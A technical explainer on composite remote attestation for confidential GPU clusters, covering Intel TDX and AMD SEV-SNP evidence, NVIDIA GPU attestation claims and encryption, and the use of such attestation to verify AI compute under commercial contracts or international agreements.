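# Composite Attestation of CPU Confidential VMs, GPUs and Interconnects in Large Clusters

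## The parts of a confidential GPU cluster and the claim to be proved

Composite attestation combines signed evidence from many hardware components into one statement that a remote party can check. In an AI cluster, the components are processors, graphics processing units (GPUs), the links and switches between the GPUs, and the network between servers. Companies that rent computing power want such a statement before they load a valuable model or private data onto machines someone else runs. A regulator, or a state that has signed an AI agreement with a rival, might want one so that it can learn what a cluster is running without taking the owner's word for it.

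Both uses build on remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about its identity and state for someone elsewhere to check. The procedure is easiest to follow with a single machine.

### One machine and one challenge

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented server. The server's disk already holds an encrypted copy of the model, and the company will hand over the decryption key only if the server is running the right software on the right hardware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly this case. The vocabulary here follows that document, which comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets many internet standards.

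While the server starts up, its hardware computes a cryptographic hash of each important piece of code before that code runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the code changes, and the recorded hash is called a measurement. The company then sends a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted, as a challenge. The server's hardware responds with evidence, a statement containing the nonce and the measurements, signed with a private key that stays inside the chip.

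A service called the verifier judges the evidence. It checks that the signing key traces back to a certificate from the chip's maker and that the nonce is the one the company sent. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements that approved firmware or software should give, which its maker or owner publishes. If everything matches, the verifier signs a result and passes it to the relying party, the party that acts on it. Here the relying party is the company, which acts on the result by releasing the key.

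Each step proves a little less than it seems to. A valid signature shows who made the chip, but not who owns it or where it is. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a firm may want to allow only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A matching measurement identifies the software, but someone must still have examined that software to decide whether it is safe. The nonce shows that the hardware signed after the challenge was sent, but the signed measurements may date from a start-up weeks earlier, and the machine's state can change a moment after the signature.

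### Why trust starts at the CPU

On an ordinary rented server, the provider can read everything because it controls the hypervisor, the host software that runs customers' virtual machines. A confidential VM removes that access by having the processor encrypt the VM's memory with a key the host software never holds. The processor also signs evidence about what it loaded into the VM at launch. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

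NVIDIA added a counterpart for GPUs with its Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. GPU confidential mode blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic on the GPU's external connections, though how much it encrypts depends on the generation. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each of these GPUs during manufacture, so the GPU can respond to a challenge with signed evidence about itself.

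This does not work. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how the H100's confidential mode operates by instrumenting NVIDIA's drivers and intercepting the traffic between them and the chip. They conclude that it "cannot operate independently". A driver inside the confidential VM sends the GPU its code and data. The driver also agrees encryption keys with the GPU through SPDM, the standard protocol by which a device proves its identity, reports measurements and sets up keys. The VM has full power to configure the GPU and holds all the sensitive data before any of it reaches the GPU. If an attacker controls the VM, a genuine, correctly working GPU will compute for the attacker, and its evidence will still pass verification.

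The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the processor and the contents of the VM as well as the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers that report security flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX, and such flaws can also compromise the GPU's protection.

Products and designs reflect the same dependence. Intel (2026) offers both GPU-only and combined attestation through its verification service, Trust Authority, but warns that GPU-only attestation is not a complete solution. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads under the cluster-management software Kubernetes, likewise treats the CPU as the trust anchor. The CPU attests to the VM, and software in the VM then checks the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a start-up sequence in which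 programs may run on the GPU only after that check has succeeded.

### Where the data goes

A batch of training data in an eight-GPU Hopper server begins in the confidential VM's private memory, where the processor keeps it encrypted. The GPU cannot read that memory. The driver therefore encrypts the batch with a key that it shares with the GPU and places the result in a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary shared memory. The host can read the buffer as well, but finds only ciphertext there. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. There the data has to lie in plain form, since the GPU must compute on it. (A newer method, TEE-IO, gives the GPU direct protected access to the VM's memory and so removes the need for the buffer, provided that both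 the processor and the GPU support it.)

The eight GPUs then exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Chips called NVSwitches route this traffic, and on the H100 server that Gu and colleagues used, every GPU has links to all four of them. Hopper's only mode for putting several GPUs into a single confidential VM, Protected PCIe, encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. On Hopper, the secrecy of data sent between GPUs depends on the four switches being genuine and correctly set up, and on nobody tapping the wires between the chips, so the switches must supply their own evidence.

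Data bound for another server leaves through a network card. The VM usually encrypts the data in software first, for example with TLS, and leaves the ciphertext in shared memory for the card to read. The card can then be left out of the trusted computing base because it handles only ciphertext. If it had direct access to plaintext, it would have to be included and attested like the other trusted components.

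### A job on 1,152 GPUs

Take a training job that uses 1,152 Hopper GPUs in 144 servers. Each server has eight GPUs, four NVSwitches and one confidential VM. The grouping is not a free choice: Protected PCIe works only in servers with eight GPUs and four switches, and it assigns all eight GPUs to the same VM. A full set of evidence then contains

144 VMs + 1,152 GPUs + 576 NVSwitches = 1,872 pieces,

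before anyone counts a network card. The same number of GPUs would fill 16 of NVIDIA's newer racks of 72, in which NVLink runs between servers as well as inside them.

Most of the available mechanisms cover only one server. Intel accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so the job needs at least 144 requests. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff, defines a common format for the result, but the format covers only one VM and its GPUs. Under the draft, the relying party should release a secret only if every component in the group passes.

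That rule is hard to satisfy with 1,872 components. If each check independently succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole set would pass on only about 15 per cent of attempts. Checks do sometimes fail when nothing is wrong with the hardware. For example, Intel's service forwards GPU evidence to a separate NVIDIA verifier by default, and Intel warns that the nonce can expire during a long delay there, which makes the attempt fail. A cluster verifier therefore needs a policy on retries, but one that allows many retries would help an attacker.

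An established pattern for attesting many parts at once is to have one part collect evidence from the others. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large network router made of several modules, each of which produces its own evidence. One module, the lead attester, collects the others' evidence and sends the verifier a statement about the whole router. They extend the idea to several routers that work as one. In *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026) propose a similar arrangement for a platform and its attached devices. A cluster needs another level on top and, most importantly, a precise idea of what the combined statement should assert.

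### The cluster claim in six parts

Roughly, the claim is that the job runs on these 1,872 components, that they protect its data, and that nothing else is involved. Nobody can test this claim directly, so it has to be split into the parts below. A cluster can fail any one of them while appearing to meet the rest.

1. Every component is genuine. Each signing key traces back to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, and the maker has not revoked it. A program that imitates a GPU should fail here.

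2. Every component is in the right mode and runs approved firmware. Being genuine is not enough. NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer setting in which all the encryption works normally but the performance counters stay open, and Nertney and Mandakolathur note that an attacker could use such counters to infer what the GPU is doing.

3. The components are bound to each other. Binding is proof that the pieces of evidence come from components that are working together, and not merely from genuine components somewhere. Without it a host can mount a relay attack, answering the challenge with genuine evidence from a different machine. The format of Kostal and colleagues has a field for binding with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". The field is optional.

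4. No other component can read or alter the data. This covers every link on the path, including the unencrypted NVLink traffic. Kostal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that GPUs never share confidential data over NVLink, an assumption that an ordinary training job on an eight-GPU Hopper server cannot meet.

5. All the components run the declared software for the same job. A VM can match its reference values exactly and still belong to a different customer, or to a second job that the owner has not mentioned. To check this the verifier needs a cluster manifest, a signed list of the components, connections and software that the job is supposed to have.

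6. All of this holds now. An attestation result describes the moment when the components produced their evidence. Kostal and colleagues treat the set of components as fixed from then on, so that attaching another GPU afterwards breaks the terms of the result. With 144 servers answering at slightly different times, even "now" means an interval, and somebody has to decide how long an interval is acceptable.

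Current tools are strongest at checking that devices are genuine and which firmware they run. In Intel's sample result for a pair of GPUs, each GPU has its own entry with its certificate status, signature check result, firmware versions and nonce. No field in the GPU entries identifies the VM or job using the GPU. A verifier could collect 1,152 valid entries of this kind from GPUs that have never communicated with each other.

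### Who the attacker is

Whether the six parts can be proved depends on what the attacker can do. The vendors' usual threat model assumes a hostile host. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who may control the boot firmware, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the peripheral devices. The attacker may also record and alter traffic between processor and GPU, try to load other firmware into a GPU, move GPUs between VMs, or remove them from the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur add basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe link or the memory bus, and attempts to replay old messages or roll back firmware.

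They exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. They also exclude denial of service, because a host can always cut the power and confidential computing is designed only to keep the data secret and unaltered.

This is a fairly sensible place for a cloud customer to draw the line, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that customers must then trust the provider to guard the hardware against physical attack. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that an operator with physical custody can run a certified workload on hardware in an uncontrolled location, and that ordinary attestation gives the verifier no cryptographic way to detect this. It proposes that the data centre vouch for the machine's location, because a provider caught tampering would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

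That reasoning fails when the owner is the one under inspection, because the party that controls physical access to the building now has something to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case, in which a state checks how a rival uses thousands of AI chips over several months. The rival controls the chips' physical surroundings, may have designed or manufactured the chips, and may be its own customer. In a rented cloud, the tenant writes the software inside the confidential VM and fears the host. Here the rival can be both tenant and host, so a VM that keeps secrets from the host does nothing to reassure the inspector about the software inside.

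Such an owner can also have chips outside the cluster. Baker and colleagues separate the checking of declared computing from the search for undeclared computing, and a cluster claim, however well proved, covers only declared computing. Denial of service also has different consequences for an inspector. A customer who gets no evidence withholds the key and loses some time, but an inspector has to decide whether the machine broke or the owner is stalling. Baker and colleagues suggest that a regime could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear inspectors have done.

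In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) judges that there is a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access. To close it, Ansari proposes a standard under which tampering should leave traces, as in nuclear inspection, rather than be impossible. Some of those traces would have to come from outside the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors install their own cameras in data centres and point them at the chips to check that nobody removes, adds or modifies any.

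## Checking the confidential virtual machine

In the example job, 144 of the 1,872 pieces of evidence come from confidential VMs. A verifier checks these first because the protection of each server's GPUs depends on its VM. It must establish that the processor is genuine and patched, that the host cannot read data inside the VM, and that the VM is running the right software, including the GPU driver and the training program.

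Intel's and AMD's evidence is alike on most of these points. The main difference concerns software that the VM loads after it has started, which Intel's evidence can cover directly and AMD's cannot. (Servers built on NVIDIA's own Vera CPU use neither format.)

### The fields of an Intel quote

Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain and calls the signed evidence about it a quote. The specification of Intel's quoting library lists a quote's fields.

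MRTD is a hash of the VM's initial contents. In practice, this is mostly the virtual firmware, the program that starts the operating system, so MRTD alone gives no information about the kernel or anything loaded after it.

RTMR0 to RTMR3 are four runtime measurement registers, for whatever the VM loads later. They start at zero. Software in the VM cannot overwrite a register but only extend it, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement together:

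new value = SHA-384(old value, new measurement)

A register's value depends on every item added to it and on their order. A malicious program can add entries once it is running, but it cannot remove the entry that recorded its own loading. The use of each register is set by convention. Phala, a company that hosts confidential VMs, describes its convention in *Attestation Fields*. RTMR0 to RTMR2 cover the operating system's boot chain, and RTMR3 covers the application through a hash of the file that lists its containers. If no program extends a register, it stays at zero and the quote is still valid.

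MRSEAM is the measurement of the TDX module, Intel software that manages confidential VMs from a protected processor mode so that the hypervisor does not have to be trusted to manage them.

The attributes field holds the debug flag. In debug mode the host can read the VM's memory and processor state, and Intel treats a VM with any bit set in the debug group as untrusted. The flag is separate from MRTD, so a VM that runs the approved image in debug mode still has the approved measurement but keeps nothing secret from the host.

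One field holds sixteen security version numbers, which show the patch level of the TDX module and the components beneath it. Intel can replace the module while VMs are running, so the newer quote format for TDX 1.5 includes both the numbers from the VM's launch and the current ones.

Report data is a 64-byte field that the guest (the software inside the VM) can fill with any content. The signature also covers this field, which usually holds a nonce, a public key, or a hash of something longer.

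The quote does not cover every setting that the host chooses when it creates a VM. The base specification of the TDX module (Intel, 2025) lists these settings. The attestation includes the attributes and the set of extended processor features, but not the host's configuration of CPUID, the instruction that software uses to find out what the processor can do. CPUID can therefore return different results in two VMs with identical quotes, so developers of a kernel for TDX have to be careful about which results it relies on.

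### How the signature leads back to Intel

The quoting enclave, a small protected program on the host, signs the quote instead of the processor. As Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes, the VM first asks the hardware for a report, which contains the measurements and the 64 bytes but is useful only on the same machine. The report then goes to the enclave, which checks that it originated on the same machine and signs it to produce the quote. The enclave uses SGX, Intel's older technology for isolating single programs, so a TDX server needs SGX switched on.

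A verifier then has to ask why it should believe the enclave's key. The enclave generates this attestation key itself and puts a hash of the public half into a report about its own code. A second key, the provisioning certification key or PCK, signs that report. Intel issues the certificate for the PCK, which is specific to one platform at one patch level. The whole chain is

quote ← attestation key ← PCK ← Intel's intermediate authority ← Intel's root.

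A server with two processors counts as one platform in this scheme if its operator has registered it with Intel. The operator has to register it again after adding or replacing a processor, and after most firmware updates that fix security flaws. Otherwise, Intel's certificate service returns a "not found" error for a server that previously worked.

Intel lists a draft specification, last updated in February 2026, for an extension that would move quoting from the enclave into the TDX module. The extension is based on DICE, a scheme in which each layer of firmware certifies the next. The patches in *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* (Xu, 2026) would let the Linux kernel use it. A verifier written only for the enclave's certificate chain will probably need an update before it can check these quotes.

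### AMD's report

On AMD processors, a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, both measures the VM and signs the evidence. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how it builds the launch measurement. As it loads each page of the VM's initial memory, it computes

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, address, page type, permissions).

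Because each step includes the previous digest, loading the same pages in a different order gives a different result. In a typical set-up where the host passes the kernel directly, the final value covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small temporary file system the kernel uses while starting), the kernel's command line and the starting state of the virtual processors. It does not cover anything the VM loads from disk or network afterwards, and the report has no equivalent of Intel's runtime registers.

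The guest policy records the conditions under which the VM was allowed to launch. It includes AMD's debug flag, which again does not change the launch measurement. The policy can also require ciphertext hiding, which stops the host from reading the VM's memory even in encrypted form. Attackers have learned about a VM by watching its ciphertext change, so Asad and colleagues suggest that verifiers consider requiring ciphertext hiding where the hardware supports it. A separate field shows whether ciphertext hiding is active on the machine.

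AMD's report contains several sets of firmware versions, and it is easy to check the wrong one. The current version is what the machine is running. The chip derived its signing key from the reported version, which can lag behind the current one after an update because AMD needs time to publish new certificates. The committed version is the oldest one the machine can return to. A hostile host can still choose any version above that minimum, so a verifier needs its own minimum for the reported version.

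The Secure Processor usually signs the attestation report with the VCEK, a key it derives from a secret fused into the chip and from the firmware versions. Each chip therefore has a different VCEK at each patch level. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the VCEK. The signature is trustworthy only if the fused secret remains secret, and researchers have extracted it from one older generation of AMD server processors.

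AMD offers the VLEK for cloud providers that do not want customers to be able to identify individual chips. AMD issues this key to the provider, and its certificate contains no chip identifier. Asad and colleagues regard the VLEK and the VCEK as equivalent proof that genuine AMD hardware signed the report. That is true for one VM, but a verifier that has to count the machines in a cluster should require the VCEK, because 144 reports signed with VCEKs can be traced to distinct chips and VLEK certificates do not allow this.

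AMD also lets the VM's owner sign a block before launch that contains the expected measurement and policy. The Secure Processor stops the launch if either differs. A hostile host can leave the block out, but then the report lacks the fingerprint of the owner's key. This can simplify work on a cluster, because the verifier can keep a list of approved signers instead of tracking the measurement of every approved image.

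| Point to check | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Software present at launch | MRTD | Launch measurement |
| Software loaded later | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | No field: needs a checked disk image or a virtual TPM |
| Who signs | Quoting enclave on the host, with a key that the PCK certifies | Secure Processor on the chip |
| Hardware that the certificate identifies | The platform, with all its processors | One chip with the VCEK, none with the VLEK |
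| Whether the firmware is recent enough | Intel's published data give a status | The verifier sets a minimum |

### From the firmware to the training program

Correct firmware and a correct kernel are not enough to protect the example job, because the NVIDIA driver, which the VM uses to control the GPUs, normally sits on the VM's disk. An operator who could replace the driver could attack the job without changing the kernel.

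Each stage generally measures the next before running it. On TDX, the firmware measures the kernel into a runtime register, and software that starts later can do the same for the driver and the containers. A register holds only one hash, so the VM usually also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the register's value from the log and, if it matches the reported value, checks each entry. The log needs no signature because a false log would not reproduce the register's value.

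On AMD, the launch measurement can be extended to cover everything on a read-only disk, including the GPU driver. The builder of the image divides the disk into blocks, hashes each block, hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until a single root hash remains. The root hash goes on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. Linux's dm-verity feature then checks each block against this tree of hashes as the VM reads it. The same method works on Intel.

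Measuring a configuration file shows which container code will run, but only if the file names each image by the image's own hash. If the file uses a label such as "latest", whoever runs the image store can move that label to different code without changing the file's hash.

Encryption is another way to protect the disk. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra et al., 2026) describes a service that rents GPU servers from anonymous owners. The service copies a standard Ubuntu image with the NVIDIA driver installed and encrypts the copy with a random key. It also computes the TDX measurements the VM should produce and stores them with the key at a key broker. When the owner starts the VM, a program in the initial ramdisk sends a quote to the broker. The broker releases the key only if the measurements of the firmware, kernel and ramdisk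 all match the stored ones.

Patidar and colleagues do not list the driver among the measured components. A verifier infers that the driver is correct because the disk came from the service and the machine's owner never had the key. This inference is reasonable when guarding against the owner, but it gives less protection against software inside the VM. If the disk is writable, a tenant with administrator rights could replace the driver without changing later quotes. The read-only disk is therefore the better choice when the tenant is also under suspicion, as in an inspection.

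None of these methods detects an attack that changes a running program in memory.

### Virtual TPMs and the provider's own layer

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip with extend-only registers, much like Intel's RTMRs, and a key for signing their contents. Operating systems have recorded their start-up in TPMs for years, so cloud providers offer confidential VMs a virtual TPM, which is software that emulates the chip. On AMD, the virtual TPM also provides the runtime measurement registers that the hardware lacks.

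If the virtual TPM ran on the host, the host could forge every register, making the evidence untrustworthy. AMD divides the inside of a VM into four privilege levels, and the virtual TPM can run at the highest level, in a small module called the SVSM, while the operating system runs at a lower one. Even a compromised kernel then cannot read or alter the virtual TPM. The launch measurement includes the SVSM, so each new version of the module needs a new reference value.

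The virtual TPM signs with its own key, which must be tied to the hardware. The SVSM can do this by putting a hash of the public key into report data and requesting a report. The verifier must check the requester's privilege level, which AMD's report includes, because a compromised kernel can also request a report containing the hash of a key the attacker generated. That report would have a valid signature and the correct launch measurement, so only the privilege level would show that the SVSM did not request it. A verifier that accepted the report would also accept any virtual TPM state the attacker signed with that key.

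If the provider's layer fills in the report data only once, at start-up, the hardware report can't carry the verifier's nonce, so the nonce has to go into the virtual TPM's signed statement. The fresh evidence then comes from software, and the hardware report behind it may be weeks old.

All this code becomes part of the trusted computing base, and on a public cloud the provider often writes it. Kostal and colleagues' result format for Microsoft's Azure cloud shows how much can come from this layer. Besides the TDX fields, it has TPM-based claims, such as whether kernel debugging was on at start-up and whether the system accepts test-signed drivers, and a field for Microsoft's own verdict on whether the VM meets Azure's baseline. A customer may accept that verdict, but an inspector should not rely on one from the company under inspection, and needs to be able to examine the layer's source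 code and confirm that rebuilding it produces the same measurement.

Alternatively, the operating system can run at the highest privilege level without the extra layer. This leaves less code to trust, but a flaw in the kernel then exposes everything in the VM.

### Running the checks

The verifier needs its reference values before the first challenge. For AMD, a public tool computes the expected launch measurement from the firmware, kernel, ramdisk, command line and number of virtual processors. This works only if the build is reproducible byte for byte, because even a timestamp inserted by the compiler can make an untampered VM fail the check.

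The checks then run in this order.

1. *Send a nonce and agree on the report data.* A good choice is a hash of the nonce together with a public key that the VM has just generated. The key matters because the verifier can later encrypt a secret to it, so that only the attested VM can read the secret. (A hash of the GPUs' evidence can go in as well.)

2. *Check the certificates.* The verifier should keep its own copy of the maker's root certificate, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false one, and should consult the revocation lists. Intel's lists and version data expire after 30 days, and Intel requires production users to cache them, so a cluster needs a cache that somebody maintains. The failure here is easy to miss. If the data have expired, Intel's verification function still returns "success" and notes the expiry in a separate output. A program that looks only at the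 return value may be using a revocation list from last year.

3. *Check the signature.* If Intel's library gives "invalid signature" or "revoked", the check is over, and Intel allows no alternative policy. On AMD, a verifier that fetches the certificate for the wrong firmware version will also see a bad signature, because the chip has a different key at each version.

4. *Compare the report data with the challenge.* When this check fails, everything else often looks perfect: the signature is valid and the measurements match, but the 64 bytes are wrong. The evidence may be an old copy or an answer to somebody else's challenge. There is also a dull explanation, which is that a 32-byte hash fills only half the space and the two sides disagree about the padding. An error of that kind should appear on all 144 servers from the first day. A mismatch on one server that used to pass deserves more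 suspicion.

5. *Check the debug flag.* Debug mode has no other symptom in the evidence, so a verifier that compares only measurements will accept the VM.

6. *Check the firmware versions.* Intel's library returns "out of date" if the platform lacks patches. It returns "configuration needed" if the patches are there but a hardware setting leaves the VM exposed, and "relaunch advised" if Intel's module received an update while the VM was running. In that last case the platform is now sound, but the VM may already have leaked secrets under the old version. On AMD the sign of trouble is a reported version below the minimum. If the current version is high enough, the operator has installed the update and the signing key has yet to catch up. Newer AMD chips also arrange the version numbers differently, and a verifier that assumes the old layout will misread them.

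7. *Compare the measurements.* An unknown image shows up as a hash that matches nothing, and a hash gives no hint of how large the change was. On Intel the position of the mismatch helps: a wrong MRTD points to the firmware, and under Phala's layout a wrong RTMR3 points to the application. AMD's single value could mean a different kernel or just one more virtual processor. The verifier has to recompute the value with each suspected change until one fits.

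The sixth check causes the most trouble in a large cluster. Intel aims to publish these security updates twice a year, and many of them require a reboot. Operators won't want to reboot 144 servers during a training run, so for some weeks a strict verifier would reject servers that it accepted before. Intel also dates each patch level, which allows a finer test: a platform is safe from a particular published flaw if its patch level is dated on or after the day Intel announced the flaw. A verifier can use this to reject servers with a flaw that matters to the job and give other outdated servers a deadline to update. The customer or inspector should set the length of that deadline in advance, because an operator with a job running will want a longer one.

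## Checking a GPU and its link to the virtual machine

Once a VM in the example job has passed its own checks, the NVIDIA driver inside it can challenge its eight GPUs. The verifier must confirm that each chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode with approved firmware, and that nobody on the host can read or change data on its way to the chip. NVIDIA describes the attestation evidence in some detail but has published little about how the GPU produces it. Much of what outsiders know about how an H100 starts comes from experiments by Gu and colleagues.

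### From power-on to shared keys

An administrator turns on confidential mode through a setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The setting takes effect at the next reset, which also wipes whatever the previous tenant left in the GPU's memory.

Three small processors inside the GPU then start in turn. The Foundation Security Processor begins with code that nobody can change after manufacture, and this code checks NVIDIA's signature on the rest of the processor's firmware. Some boards carry a separate security chip that checks the same firmware as well. Next comes the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU from then on, and last SEC2, which handles much of the work specific to confidential mode. (The order may differ on Blackwell. Its driver contains code for starting the GPU System Processor from SEC2.)

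The driver in the VM supplies the GPU System Processor's firmware. It places two firmware images in ordinary shared memory, where the host can tamper with them. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first image into the GPU, checks its signature and only then runs it, and the first image loads and checks the second in the same way. Copying first prevents the host from swapping an image between the check and the copy. A host that corrupts the images can stop the GPU from starting but cannot make it run different firmware.

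The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key that it derives from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Different firmware therefore gives a different signing key, as with AMD's VCEK. NVIDIA also burns an identity key into the GPU during manufacture, and the GPU uses that key only to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

The driver and the GPU System Processor then open an SPDM session. They perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties can agree on a secret over a line that others are listening to. From this master secret both sides derive separate keys for each kind of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 6 keys for the GPU System Processor, 6 for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU:

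8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels = 32 keys.

Confidential mode also closes most of the window through which a host normally reads and writes the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues read all 16 megabytes of the window on an H100, four bytes at a time, with the mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 locations still gave a value. NVIDIA needs some registers open so that the host can manage the card, but it has not published what these ones do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to. A cloud customer can probably accept not knowing, but an inspector has no means of judging whether the open registers are safe.

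### The signed report and the reference manifests

The verifier now sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report with up to 64 measurements. Each is a hash of a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA chose the settings that matter most for security. The report doesn't cover the program running on the GPU or the model in its memory, so evidence about those has to come from the VM.

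A chain of five certificates links the report to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and identity key, and the driver supplies the three above them, including NVIDIA's root. As with the processors' certificates, the verifier uses its own copy of the root. It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

The verifier needs reference values to judge the measurements. NVIDIA publishes these values in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs). One manifest covers the driver release and another covers the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card, because NVIDIA updates the two separately. The verifier uses the driver and VBIOS versions in the report to download the matching manifests, then checks their signatures and compares each measurement with the permitted values.

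The verifier looks up the manifests for whatever versions the GPU reports, so an old driver with a known flaw will still match its manifest. A match shows that the firmware is NVIDIA's, but not that it is recent. The relying party has to set minimum versions itself, as it does for AMD's processors, or depend on NVIDIA to withdraw old manifests.

NVIDIA can put a manifest's certificate on hold to withdraw the manifest provisionally, and its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* has a column for this status. According to the same page, once a Hopper server used for confidential computing has firmware 1.8.0 or later, NVIDIA does not support downgrading it to 1.7.1 or earlier.

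### Reading the verifier's token

The verifier can run inside the VM or as a remote service. Either way, it produces a token, which is a structured list of claims about each GPU. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines 31 claims in version 3.0, the current format. The table lists the ones that decide most cases, without the prefix "x-nvidia-gpu-" that most of them have.

| Claim | What a bad value means |
|---|---|
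| attestation-report-cert-chain | The signing key's certificate is expired, revoked or invalid, so nothing else in the report counts |
| attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match | The certificate belongs to a key derived under different firmware from the firmware in the report |
| attestation-report-signature-verified | Somebody altered the report, or another key signed it |
| attestation-report-nonce-match | The report is old, or answers a different challenge |
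| driver-rim-fetched, vbios-rim-fetched | The verifier could not get the manifest, perhaps because of an outage |
| driver-rim-signature-verified, vbios-rim-signature-verified | The manifest may be false, which makes the comparison worthless |
| driver-rim-version-match, vbios-rim-version-match | The manifest is for another version |
| vbios-index-no-conflict | Both manifests set a value for the same measurement |
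| measres | At least one measurement differs from the manifest |
| secboot | The GPU started without Secure Boot, the feature that restricts it to signed firmware |
| dbgstat | The GPU's debugging facilities are open |

A conflict between manifests is more likely to come from an incompatible driver and VBIOS than from an attack. A failed signature check on the GPU's report is much more serious, and no retry policy should override it.

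The token also has an overall result, but the relying party must make two further checks itself. First, it must compare the nonce in the token with the one it sent. The nonce-match claim shows only that the report contains the nonce given to the verifier, so it would also be true if an attacker submitted last month's report with last month's nonce. Second, the relying party must check that the per-GPU claims match the hash in the top-level token. Software that skips this check could accept one GPU's result alongside another GPU's details.

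For a cluster, the most useful field may be the "ueid", or universal entity identifier. A verifier collecting 1,152 tokens should find 1,152 different identifiers. If it finds fewer, at least one GPU has supplied more than one token.

Older formats are still in use, and the versions differ in the detail they give about a failed check. Version 2.0 has one true-or-false claim for the report's certificate chain, covering expiry, revocation and the firmware match, so a false value could mean an expired certificate or the wrong firmware. Version 3.0 separates these. But the remote verifier's version 1.0 format lists which measurements differed and gives both values, which is more useful to an operator investigating a failed GPU than the 3.0 list, which has only "success" or "fail". NVIDIA's description of the architecture check still lists only Ampere and Hopper as acceptable, although NVIDIA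 supports confidential mode on Blackwell. Anyone who writes a policy from that page should test it on a Blackwell GPU first.

### The ready state

When a GPU is in full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until a "GPU-Ready" bit is set, according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA's attestation software normally sets this bit after the checks succeed. If a GPU passes every check but programs still fail to start, this bit is the first thing to look at.

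The bit prevents accidents, such as a script loading the model before anyone has checked the GPU. It does not prove that the GPU was attested, because the VM's user can set it by hand without running any check. In developer mode, which leaves the performance counters open, the bit is already set at start-up. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, but a VM that never requests attestation will still use it. An outside verifier should therefore ignore the bit and use the VM's measurements to check the software that sets it.

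The state can also be lost without an attack. If the driver unloads while no program is using the GPU, the session keys disappear, and the GPU can't start a new SPDM session until a reset has wiped its memory. A GPU that has already passed attestation may then need to be reset and attested again. NVIDIA provides a background program that keeps the driver loaded to prevent this.

### Bounce buffers and the counter that stops replay

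When data passes through a bounce buffer, software in the VM handles encryption at one end and a GPU copy engine handles it at the other.

The encryption method is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It takes a key, a 96-bit initialisation vector (IV) and the data, and produces two outputs:

AES-GCM(key, IV, data) → ciphertext, tag.

If anyone changes even one bit of the ciphertext, the receiver computes a different tag from the one sent and rejects the message. The sender must use a different IV for every message under the same key. If the sender reuses one, an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts to learn about both messages, and may be able to forge new ones.

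NVIDIA uses a counter for the IV, which also protects against replay. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the sender and receiver each keep a copy of the counter and advance it after each message. The receiver ignores any IV that arrives with the message. If the host replays message 500 when the receiver expects 501, the receiver tries to decrypt it with IV 501, the tag does not match, and the transfer fails. The same failure occurs if the host drops a message or delivers it out of order.

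NVIDIA warns that the message counter in the IV can run out, which crashes applications. If all 96 bits of the IV counted messages, they would allow about 8 × 10²⁸ of them, enough for a billion a second over more than two trillion years, so the part that counts messages must be much smaller. Gu and colleagues found that several channels share a key but keep separate counters, which would explain this, because some bits must then be needed to keep the channels' IVs apart.

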